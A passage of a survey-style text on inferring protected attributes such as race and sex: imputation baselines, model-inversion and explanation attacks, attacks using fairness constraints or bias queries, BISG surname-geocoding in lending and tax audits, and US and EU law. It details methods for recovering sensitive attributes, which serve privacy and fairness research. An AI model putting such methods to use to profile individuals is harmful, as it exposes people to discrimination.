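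Access to the model hardly mattered when the attacker had 5,000 records, but with fewer records the white-box attacks did much better than imputation. Jayaraman and Evans also gave the attacker samples from unusually large or small hospitals and census districts, which brought the total to 18 settings, and tried three versions of each attack. By the paper's rounded figures, the white-box attacks beat imputation by more than the error margins in 30 of 54 comparisons, and the black-box attacks did so in 8. In all but three of the white-box wins, the attacker had only 500 or 50 records.

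Part of this advantage may be due to a poor imputer, and a simpler one might have closed some of the gap. The imputer found Asian people less accurately with 500 records than with 50, although more data shouldn't hurt a good method. With 50 records it was also worse than chance at finding Hispanic patients.

### What the model reveals about people outside its data

The white-box attack seems to recover patterns in the population rather than facts stored about particular people. Jayaraman and Evans found about 39 Hispanic patients whom imputation missed but the attack identified. After they deleted those patients' records and retrained the model, the attack still identified about 23 of them.

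They also tried *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result of a computation. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $R$ of possible results, a training procedure $A$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[A(D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in R] + \delta$$

The experiment used differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, so adding a person's record could make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the tiny $\delta$. The white-box attack worked about as well as before. On Texas-100X, 49% of its picks were correct among patients in the training data and 48% among patients outside it. Being in the training data made almost no difference, as differential privacy is meant to ensure, but the model still revealed how ethnicity relates to the other columns.

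### Choosing the baseline

Francis and Wagner want the strongest possible baseline, so their imputer can use any prediction method and all the original data except the target's record. If an attack can't do better than the imputer, the release reveals nothing specific to the target.

Some well-known attacks look much weaker by this standard. In 2014, Fredrikson and colleagues attacked a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Their attack was 22% more precise than guessing based only on how common each value was. According to Francis and Wagner, the advantage falls to 3% if the baseline is the same attack on patients outside the training data.

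The US Census Bureau had a similar problem when it argued that its 2010 tables were vulnerable because an attacker could infer people's race and ethnicity from their age, sex and block. In 2022 Francis did better than this attack by guessing that everyone had the most common race and ethnicity on their block. In 2023 the Bureau revised its analysis to leave out people who belong to their block's majority. It could still predict race and ethnicity with 95% precision for 0.3% of the population, or roughly 900,000 people.

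An average over everyone would hide such a small group. Francis and Wagner therefore measure precision and recall together, so that an attack counts as dangerous if it's reliable for even a few people. In their tests on moderately anonymised data, this measure flagged over 25% of attacks that the earlier method had classified as safe.

Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, object that no real attacker has a sample just like the training data. They call imputation from such a sample *ideal* and imputation from a sample that differs from the training data *practical*. They also designed an attack that first finds the people whose attribute it can predict best. It queries the model with each possible value of the attribute and looks for groups, such as occupations, in which the value changes the model's confidence most. This requires no labelled sample.

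The table shows its accuracy on Adult. The target seems to be marital status, since its two values are split 52 to 48, which doesn't fit sex or race.

| Method | Everyone | Best 10%, chosen by occupation | Best 10%, chosen by several columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the model | 70.6% | 81.7% | 86.8% |
| Ideal imputation | 74.5% | 81.5% | 77.9% |
| Practical imputation | 65.1% | 65.2% | 68.7% |

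Over everyone, ideal imputation does better than the attack, in line with the earlier finding. But in the last column the attack is 9 points better, so averages had hidden a group that the model exposes. Kabir and colleagues report even larger effects on other data, including 100% accuracy for sex in 1% of the Texas records. Those results are less informative because the researchers sampled the other data, but not Adult, to make the attribute's link to the outcome much stronger in some groups than in others.

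The ideal baseline is better for testing whether a release exposes the people in it, while the practical baseline is better for testing whether the release helps an outsider. An attack could beat the practical baseline but not the ideal one, as the white-box attacks on Texas-100X did when labelled records were scarce.

Researchers have since applied the same distinction to other kinds of releases. *SoK* (2026) studies attacks on synthetic tables, which contain artificial records that imitate real ones, and concludes that "every better imputer is a better attack". *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) uses a separate sample from the same population to check that its attack on synthetic data learns more than imputation would. *DeSIA* (2025), which attacks published statistics, replaces the protected attribute with random values so that the other columns carry no information about it. Any success above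 chance must then come from the statistics.

### Leaks through explanations

Some companies provide an explanation with each prediction, usually a number for each feature that shows how much that feature raised or lowered the score. In *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, Duddu and Boutet (2022) trained classifiers to predict sex and race from these numbers.

When sex is one of the model's inputs, its own explanation can reveal it directly. One of the methods they tested, integrated gradients, computes

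$$\phi_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \times \text{average gradient for feature } i$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the feature's mean. If men are coded as 1 and women as 0, and 68% of people are men, the first factor is 0.32 for a man and −0.68 for a woman. So if being male always raises the model's score, the explanation for sex is positive for men and negative for women. On Adult, the classifiers that used all the explanations reached an F1 of 0.91 to 0.96 for sex.

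The results are much weaker when sex and race are not among the model's inputs. Duddu and Boutet report only precision, recall and F1, and don't say which group they scored in each dataset. But when the classifier labels everyone a member of that group, the precision equals the group's base rate.

| Attribute and data | F1 from explanations | F1 from labelling everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, Adult | 0.82 to 0.85 | 0.81 |
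| Race, Adult | 0.92 to 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Sex, COMPAS | 0.86 to 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Sex, credit cards | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Sex, law students | 0.54 to 0.70 | 0.72 |

Only the predictions of sex in Adult beat the trivial baseline, and only slightly. The credit data covers 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan and is not the German credit dataset. About 60% of these customers are women, so women were probably the scored group. The data has no race column, so it's unclear what the paper's "race" result measures.

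In this version of the attack, the attacker chooses the inputs and so already knows the person's ordinary features. The random forest that Oneto and colleagues trained on such features had an F1 of 0.90 for men in Adult, higher than any score from explanations.

Duddu and Boutet argue that imputation can't explain their results because sex and race are almost uncorrelated with everything else. They report a correlation of 0.01 between sex and income in Adult, but the income shares given earlier imply about 0.22, so their argument doesn't hold for that dataset. Their experiments show that explaining a protected input is risky, but they don't show that explanations of ordinary features reveal more than the features themselves.

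### When fairness hides the attribute

Making a model fairer can protect people's attributes from one kind of attacker. Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, consider someone who sees a person's final decision and nothing else. They score the attack by balanced accuracy (BA), which is 1 minus the balanced error rate, and prove that the best possible attack has

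$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\,(1 + |\text{DP}|)$$

where DP is the demographic parity gap. This is the earlier equation for the balanced error rate in another form. Without a gap, the attacker can only guess. With the gap of 0.171 that Kenfack and colleagues measured for an ordinary income model on Adult, the limit is 0.59. Aalmoes and colleagues got 0.58 for sex from their own model's decisions on Adult, and 0.68 from its probabilities, which contain more information.

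Equal opportunity doesn't offer the same protection. A perfect income model for Adult would satisfy it, but the model's parity gap of 20 points would let someone infer the protected attribute from its predictions with a balanced accuracy of 0.60.

In their experiments, training for demographic parity brought the attacks close to 0.50 but lowered the model's accuracy on Adult by 15%. A drop this large is avoidable, since Kenfack and colleagues nearly eliminated the gap on Adult with a loss of about 2 points. An earlier study, *Dikaios* (2022), had less encouraging results for fairness training, whose effect on privacy varied a lot with the sizes of the groups.

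### When fairness reveals the attribute

*Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who knows the features, outcomes and decisions for everyone in the training data and knows that the model satisfies a fairness rule.

Suppose a lender accepts applicants A and B and rejects C and D. From their features, the attacker is sure that A and C are men and D is a woman, but can't tell about B. If the lender accepts equal shares of men and women, B must be a woman. If B were a man, the lender would have accepted two of three men and no women.

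On real data, the attacker first guesses everyone's sex with a random forest. A program then changes the least certain guesses until they satisfy the fairness rule, making as few changes as possible. On Adult, with a model trained for demographic parity, the results were:

| Attacker's information | Accuracy for sex |
|---|---|
| Features and true incomes | 80.8% |
| The same, plus the model's decisions | 81.4% |
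| The same, plus knowledge that the decisions satisfy parity | 85.8% |

The model's decisions alone added almost nothing, while the fairness rule added over 4 points. Knowing that the model satisfied equal opportunity barely helped, because equal opportunity applies only to the minority of people with high incomes.

However, the initial guess was below average, so the correction only raised it to the usual 84% to 88%. A better classifier might gain less, though Ferry and colleagues found improvements of up to 6 points for race in the newer census data.

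Aalmoes and colleagues reply that companies are unlikely to reveal how they trained their models. But an attacker might guess the rule from legal requirements, and Ferry and colleagues found that their method still worked well when the attacker had to estimate the rule.

Answers to fairness questions can reveal even more. Some lenders let a compliance team see protected attributes but hide them from developers, who can ask the team for a model's gap, such as men's acceptance rate minus women's. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2022) shows how a developer could use the answers to learn a person's sex. Suppose the test file has 670 men and 330 women, and the developer submits a model that accepts only one person. The gap is positive (1/670, or 0.0015) if that person is a man and negative (−1/330, or −0.0030) if that person is a woman.

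A model that accepts only one person would look suspicious, so the developer could instead submit two normal models that differ only in their decision about that person, and subtract one model's gap from the other's. Repeating this for everyone takes about as many questions as there are people. If one group is small, a technique called compressed sensing needs far fewer. The number grows in proportion to $N_0 \log(n/N_0)$, where $N_0$ is the number of people in the small group and $n$ is the number in the file. For 100 people in a file of 10,000, that expression is about 460.

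Hamman and colleagues propose adding random noise to each answer to satisfy differential privacy. The simplest method adds enough noise for the worst possible file, such as one with a single woman, where changing one person's recorded sex could change the gap greatly. In the file above, such a change moves the gap by less than half a percentage point. Their method uses *smooth sensitivity* to adapt the noise to the actual file, which keeps the answers more useful.

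These findings are compatible because the attackers know different things. The lender in the four-person example accepts one man and one woman, so someone who sees only that B was accepted learns nothing about B's sex. The attacker learns B's sex by combining the fairness rule with facts about the other three people. The developer gets answers that the compliance team computed from the true attributes, so even a perfectly fair final model offers no protection against the developer. A company could therefore publish a fair model's decisions quite safely and still leak people's attributes through detailed fairness reports.

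### Is a correct guess a violation?

Many of these attacks reveal patterns that hold for people in general. Legal questions aside, researchers disagree about whether using such a pattern to guess someone's race or sex violates their privacy.

On one view, a model violates a person's privacy only through what that person's own record adds to what can be inferred about them. Francis and Wagner trace this principle to the first paper on differential privacy and its example of the radio host Terry Gross. Someone who knows that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can work out her height from a table of averages, even if she isn't in the data. Jayaraman and Evans cite Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, for the argument that such inferences are "science". If they counted as violations, publishing that most construction workers are men would violate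 the privacy of every construction worker.

Jayaraman and Evans cite a counterargument from Graham Cormode, who argued in 2011 that a population pattern is a privacy risk if it allows more accurate guesses about individuals, whether or not they are in the data. Jayaraman and Evans largely agree, provided the pattern wasn't already public. If an employer infers the sex of a job applicant who hid it to avoid discrimination, it doesn't help her that the inference came from other people's records.

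The two views also suggest different remedies. Withholding a person's record prevents a leak that comes from that record, but not one that comes from a pattern across many records. For the second kind, the only options are to restrict access to the model or change what it reveals. Differential privacy is good evidence that taking part in a dataset is safe, but it doesn't show that releasing a model trained on it is harmless.

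Large language models may make the second problem harder to control. They have learned many population patterns from text, so someone could ask one to guess the sex or ethnicity of a letter's author without first collecting labelled examples. The white-box attacks on Texas-100X had their biggest advantage when such examples were scarce. If a language model can supply the missing knowledge, restricting access to one hospital's model would protect patients less.

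Neither view deals much with wrong guesses. With 50 labelled records, the white-box attack picked out 100 patients as Hispanic, and half of them were not. On Adult, 23% of the people the random forest labelled as women were men. Someone who discriminates based on such guesses also harms the people who were misclassified, even though the guesses revealed nothing true about them.

The categories can also be wrong. Adult records only two sexes, and Ferry and colleagues divide race into "White" and "other". A classifier trained on such data gives a non-binary person one of two wrong labels and treats Black and Asian people as a single group. Its accuracy doesn't reflect these mistakes, because the test data uses the same categories.

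## Inferred race and sex in practice and in law

US lenders have estimated their customers' race for years, mostly to check their own decisions for discrimination. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Regulation B, which implements the act, stops lenders from asking most applicants about their race or sex, but they may ask for age and so don't need to infer it. Mortgages are the main exception to the ban on asking, because a separate law requires lenders to collect and report race and sex. For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, lenders have to avoid racial discrimination without knowing applicants' race.

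Regulation B lets a lender ask about race to test its own compliance, but lenders generally don't. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how US financial institutions test for discrimination. Lenders were nervous about collecting demographic data, and an accepted way to estimate race gave them another reason not to ask.

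The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that oversees lenders, lacked the same data when it investigated them. In 2013 it used estimated race in a case against the car lender Ally, which agreed to pay $98 million. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explained the method. The CFPB didn't require lenders to use the method, but according to Black and colleagues, many took the paper as tacit permission to do so. To estimate sex, the CFPB used first names and the Social Security Administration's records of baby names.

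### Race from a surname and an address

The method is called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial mix of people who share an applicant's surname, then adjusts it for where the applicant lives. For race $r$, surname $s$ and area $g$,

$$\Pr(r \mid s, g) = \frac{\Pr(r \mid s)\,\Pr(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} \Pr(r' \mid s)\,\Pr(g \mid r')}$$

The first factor comes from a census list of surnames. The second is the share of all US adults of that race who live in the area. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities for all the groups add up to 1.

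The CFPB works through the example of a person named Smith in California:

| Group | Share of Smiths | Share of the group's US adults in California | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 0.0580 | 72.0% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 0.0134 | 16.6% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.0043 | 5.4% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.0029 | 3.5% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.0013 | 1.7% |
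| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.0007 | 0.8% |

California has 12% of all US adults but only 6% of Black adults, so living there lowers the probability that someone with the surname Smith is Black from 22% to 17%.

In practice the CFPB used much smaller areas, usually census block groups, and these can change the result far more. By the same formula, a Smith who lives in a neighbourhood with 800 Black and 200 White adults has an 87% chance of being Black. In a neighbourhood with 20 Black and 980 White adults, the chance is 3%, so a Black person named Smith will almost certainly count as White there.

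The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. It would be less accurate if, for instance, Black people named Jones tended to live in different places from other Black people. The surname list also leaves out names with fewer than 100 holders, so it covers only about 90% of the population.

### Checks against self-reported race

Mortgage records include applicants' race, so the CFPB could compare its estimates with the recorded race. It collected 216,798 applications from 2011 and 2012 and dropped the 12% whose surname or address it couldn't match. The last two columns of the table are calculated from its counts of applicants at each level of probability. They show the results if an auditor assigns people to a group when their estimated probability of belonging to it is at least 80%.

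| Group | Applicants | AUC, BISG | AUC, surname only | AUC, address only | Share of group found at 80% | Share of labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 157,856 | 0.943 | 0.897 | 0.839 | 88% | 97% |
| Black | 11,871 | 0.954 | 0.868 | 0.896 | 39% | 89% |
| Hispanic | 11,073 | 0.945 | 0.930 | 0.839 | 65% | 87% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 8,646 | 0.972 | 0.965 | 0.836 | 73% | 85% |
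| Multiracial | 741 | 0.685 | 0.708 | 0.602 | 0% | 0 of 3 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 248 | 0.684 | 0.591 | 0.657 | 0.4% | 1 of 6 |

A name and an address predict race much better than the columns of a typical census file, from which a logistic regression could identify White people with an AUC of only 0.682. But BISG, which infers race from surname and address, is close to useless for the two smallest groups.

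The row for Black applicants also shows that a high AUC does not guarantee accurate labels. BISG ranks a Black applicant above a non-Black one 95% of the time, yet the 80% threshold misses 61% of Black applicants. *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023) explains that surnames are less informative for Black Americans than for Hispanic or Asian people because Black and White Americans share many surnames, largely as a legacy of slavery.

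The CFPB avoided thresholds and used BISG's probabilities directly, but they weren't well calibrated for mortgage applicants. Adding up each applicant's probability of being Black gave an estimate of 14,262 Black applicants, 20% more than the real number. Of the applicants with a 30% to 40% probability of being Black, only 23% were Black. BISG reflects the whole US population, and mortgage applicants are more often White.

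Later checks on other data gave similar results. Zhang (2018), in *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies*, found that BISG predicted reported race better than the simpler methods on mortgage data. *STRATA* (2025) reports that BISG assigns 85% of Florida voters to the right group. It also cites Argyle and Barber's finding that BISG often classifies members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as White.

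Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, also used Florida's voter file. Assigning each voter to the most likely race overstated the White share by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2 points. Averaging the probabilities was more accurate, understating the White share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8 points.

Inferring race from surnames can also misclassify women who take their husbands' surnames, because the estimate is then based on the racial mix of people with the husband's name. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) predicts that the resulting bias will be largest for groups whose women most often marry men of another race and adopt their surnames. An audit of how lenders treat women of a particular race could therefore be less reliable than one of men.

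### What the errors do to lending estimates

Greenwald and colleagues measured the effect on small business loans. They first looked at about 28,000 borrowers from a government loan programme, some of whom had stated their race. BISG labels had a correlation of only 0.52 with self-reported Black race, with more than twice as many errors as correctly identified Black borrowers. A second measure, based on a classifier applied to LinkedIn photographs plus a manual review, had a correlation of 0.87.

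They then compared approval rates for about 12,000 applicants on Lendio, an online loan marketplace. When race was inferred with BISG, lenders approved Black applicants 1.3 percentage points less often than others. When it was inferred from photographs, the difference was 2.3 points, so BISG understated the gap by 43%. Race inferred from photographs can also be wrong, but it may be closer to what matters for discrimination, since a loan officer reacts to how an applicant looks.

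Greenwald and colleagues suggest that some lenders may be responding to how the gap is measured. If a regulator measures it with BISG, a lender can improve its figures by approving more applicants to whom BISG assigns a high probability of being Black, whatever their race. A White applicant named Smith in the mostly Black neighbourhood above would count as 87% Black. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because random labelling errors also shrink a measured gap, as the earlier formula for audits showed.

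They also estimated what would happen if regulators used actual race. More loans would go to Black borrowers, but lending would shift toward richer and better-educated areas with fewer Black households. BISG tends to miss Black borrowers with high incomes, who would gain from the change.

A better statistical estimator is another possible remedy, besides more accurate labels. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) aims for one that doesn't systematically overstate or understate racial gaps.

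### Racial disparities in tax audits

The best-known public use of BISG is in a study of tax audits. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't record taxpayers' race or use it to choose whom to audit. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), by Elzayn, Smith and other academic and government researchers, tested whether the IRS nevertheless audited Black taxpayers at higher rates. It covered about 148 million returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits.

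The researchers used the weighted and straight-line estimates described earlier. To check that the true gap lay between them, they matched some taxpayers to voter records that include race. Elzayn and colleagues later extended this approach to other measures of fairness.

The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. If 13% of taxpayers are Black, the lower ratio corresponds to audit rates of about 1.2% for Black taxpayers and 0.4% for others, and the higher ratio to 1.7% and 0.4%.

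Most of the difference arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. In simulations, choosing the returns with the most underreported tax would not have led to more audits of Black claimants. Trying to avoid audits that end with no change to the tax bill, or looking for wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax, did tend to have that effect. In May 2023 the head of the IRS told the Senate that the agency's own initial research supported the finding.

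### How lenders screen for proxies

Lenders also try to keep proxies out of their models. At the firms that Black and colleagues studied, reviewers usually start by reading the list of features and asking whether any is a protected attribute or an obvious proxy for one, and whether each has an intuitive link to creditworthiness. The correlation checks described earlier come next. Many institutions keep colour-coded lists in which red features are banned, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible connection to credit.

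Like Sharma's test, this review can miss proxies that reveal the group only in combination.

The models with the greatest effect on customers also get a disparate impact analysis, usually with BISG labels. Many firms calculate the *adverse impact ratio*, which is used in the four-fifths rule. Practice varies a lot beyond that. One institution compares a model's predicted default rates for each group with past rates, and considers the model low-risk if it doesn't widen the difference between groups. A lawyer at another institution said it often doesn't test models built on standard credit data, partly because it wouldn't know what to change.

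If the gap is too large, the firm looks for a *less discriminatory alternative*, a model that performs about as well with a smaller gap. The most common method is to remove one feature at a time and retrain. Several interviewees considered this outdated for complex models. The earlier experiments suggest why, since deleting the strongest proxy for race from census data made almost no difference. A few firms train thousands of candidate models and pick the fairest of those within 1% or 2% of the best performance. Others accept no loss in performance, and one interviewee had heard developers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful.

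Many firms hide race data from the people who build the models. Some developers learn only that they have to change a model, not what was wrong with it. One institution gives its developers an automatic bias estimator but limits how often they can run it, because unlimited use would be a "backhanded way of getting to the demographic information". Hamman and colleagues demonstrated mathematically that repeated bias estimates can leak this information.

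The interviews don't show how common these practices are. The sample left out smaller institutions and state regulators, and people may describe their own compliance work favourably. But the participants were often critical of their employers and broadly agreed about why the work happened. One said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review".

### Is using an inferred label disparate treatment?

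US law distinguishes disparate impact, described earlier, from *disparate treatment*, which means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. A lender that refused applicants because a formula gave them a high probability of being Black would be acting on race, and would have trouble defending itself by saying that it had only estimated their race. The same problem arises if the lender uses the probability to help Black applicants.

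Using inferred labels only to measure a gap is much safer. According to the CFPB, federal banking regulators' examination procedures explicitly allowed surrogates for protected characteristics, such as surnames for ethnicity and first names for sex.

The difficult cases fall between using group labels for measurement and using them to make decisions. Many of the fairness methods described earlier use the labels to train a model that doesn't receive them when it makes decisions. Lawyers at many lenders consider even this too risky, although Black and colleagues disagree. At one firm, lawyers let developers use demographic data to choose among finished models, but not to train them directly.

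The Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) helps explain the caution. New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam, which Feldman and colleagues used as a dataset, because White candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, which the city could have justified only with strong evidence that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact. *Ricci* concerned employment, but a lender that changes a model because of a racial gap could face a similar argument. If disparate impact is no longer illegal, the lender also loses its best defence, which is that it changed the model to avoid liability for disparate impact.

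Lenders can still defend searching for a fairer model as ordinary good practice. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) gives the example of a lender whose model relies heavily on postcodes, even though a model based on credit scores would cost about the same and be less closely tied to race. The paper, which predates the CFPB's rewrite of Regulation B, argued that the law clearly required the lender to use the second model.

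### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. That month the CFPB told its staff it would no longer pursue redlining or bias cases based solely on statistical evidence. A case based on BISG usually depends on such evidence, because nobody can identify a decision-maker who knew an applicant's race.

By June 2026 the CFPB had finalised a rule that removes disparate-impact liability from Regulation B. According to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written on behalf of lawyers challenging the rule, Regulation B also now has a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying. It also prohibits some *special purpose credit programs*, which lend on special terms to disadvantaged groups, according to the same article. The CFPB withdrew its guidance on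 those programmes in June (PYMNTS, *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers*, 2026).

Regulation B still prohibits disparate treatment, which can include using proxies. The CFPB's November 2025 proposal described proxy discrimination as using a neutral-looking criterion to intentionally favour or disfavour a group. A sensitive-feature classifier can show that a criterion reveals race, but not why a lender chose it. The new approach is close to what *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) called perhaps the most lenient way to apply ECOA, which presumes a model lawful if it predicts a legitimate business outcome and its inputs include no protected attributes or proxies.

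The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

Lenders could still face lawsuits. The CFPB can change its regulation but not ECOA, and Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found that the act covers disparate impact. The Supreme Court has never decided whether it does, but ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued the CFPB over the new rule on 29 October 2026, in what Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes as the second such suit.

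Some states are filling part of the gap. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over claims including that its underwriting model had a disparate impact. The model's features included the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which the state said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

In early September 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reported that California's legislature had passed a bill to strengthen the state's own enforcement. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Fair Lending Examination Act about four weeks later (McNamara, 2026, *California fair lending, condo bills force lenders to adjust*). The act appears to be AB 801, which *Asm. Mia Bonta's AB 801 Targets Lending Bias* (Jack, 2026) described in July as requiring fair-lending reviews of financial institutions.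 Regular examinations could matter more than the threat of lawsuits, since the lenders that Black and colleagues studied worried more about examiners than about private litigation.

### European law

The European Union also bans indirect discrimination, its counterpart to disparate impact, by race or sex in access to goods and services. But its data protection law makes it harder to test for racial discrimination. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing *special categories* of data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies.

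The Court of Justice considered inferred data in case C-184/20 (2022). Lithuania required some people in publicly funded jobs to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. A partner's name is not in itself special-category data, but readers could often deduce a person's sexual orientation from it. The Court ruled that publishing information from which sexual orientation could be deduced counted as processing special-category data.

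An auditor who uses surnames to estimate customers' ethnicity is therefore very likely processing special-category data, even though the inputs are ordinary. This is probably true even when the estimates are uncertain. In case C-21/23 (2024), the Court treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, although the customers might have been buying for someone else. It is less clear whether a file of surnames is special-category data when nobody tries to infer anything from it.

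Article 9 does not list sex or age as special categories of data. A bank that predicts a customer's sex from its records is still processing personal data and needs a lawful reason to do so, but it doesn't need one of the Article 9 exceptions. A European bank can therefore audit its decisions for differences between men and women much more easily than for differences between ethnic groups.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act makes an exception for audits by letting providers of high-risk systems process special-category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Act classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access to the special-category data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the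 bias.

Article 10(5) covers only providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. A bank that buys a credit model couldn't rely on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to change this in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. A new Article 4a would replace Article 10(5) and extend the exception to organisations that use AI systems, and to systems that aren't high-risk. The Commission also wanted to relax the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary".

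Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a deal in May 2026 that kept the stricter test. The deal also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027. Lenders will therefore be allowed to use sensitive data in audits before most of the obligations that would give them a reason to do so take effect.

Even with permission, European lenders can't simply copy the US method, BISG, because it depends on official tables of surnames by race and on detailed local figures. Chasalow and colleagues say these rarely exist outside the United States.

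### Should auditors be allowed to infer race?

The main argument for allowing inference is that without it there is often no fairness audit at all. Nobody could have measured the racial disparity in tax audits, for example, without estimates of race. Inference also works on decisions that an organisation has already made, whereas a new question on an application form helps only with future ones. Auditors can publish a gap between groups without revealing guesses about individuals.

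Opponents can point out that BISG's errors are systematic and concentrated among particular people, such as Black people in wealthy areas. An auditor who trusts a result like the one for Lendio may also clear a lender that discriminates. An estimate with known limits is better than no estimate, but only if the auditor reports those limits and keeps investigating even when the measured gap is small.

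Inference can also give organisations a reason not to collect better data, as it did for the lenders that Black and colleagues studied. In 2010, Congress ordered lenders to collect self-reported race for small business loans. The CFPB didn't issue the rule until 2023, against strong opposition from banks, and has since postponed its deadlines.

Privacy is a more basic objection. A person who leaves the race question blank may not want a computer to answer it. A file of estimated race can also remain after the audit, and someone could later use it to exclude the people the audit was meant to protect. Supporters can reply that banning audits wouldn't remove this danger, since anyone with a customer list and public census tables can run BISG. That reply is weaker in countries without such tables, where creating a method to infer ethnicity would create a new risk.

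Chasalow and colleagues inferred people's groups using lists of typical names for each group, which a large language model can write, instead of the census surname table. They tested the method on Lebanon's voter registry, where the groups were religious sects, and on Chinese and Japanese people in the 1900 US census. Researchers could use it to study discrimination that nobody has been able to measure, but it also makes it easier for a government or an employer to find members of a minority.

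Combining inference with a small voluntary survey avoids some of these problems. After a settlement with the US housing department in 2022, Meta built a system to reduce racial differences in who sees housing advertisements. According to Elzayn and colleagues, the system estimates race with a version of BISG that satisfies differential privacy, and Meta also worked with the polling company YouGov to survey users, outside its platform, about their race. Such a survey lets an auditor check the estimates against people's own answers without asking everyone. But people who choose to answer may differ from those who don't, and the auditor can't tell from the answers how much that matters.
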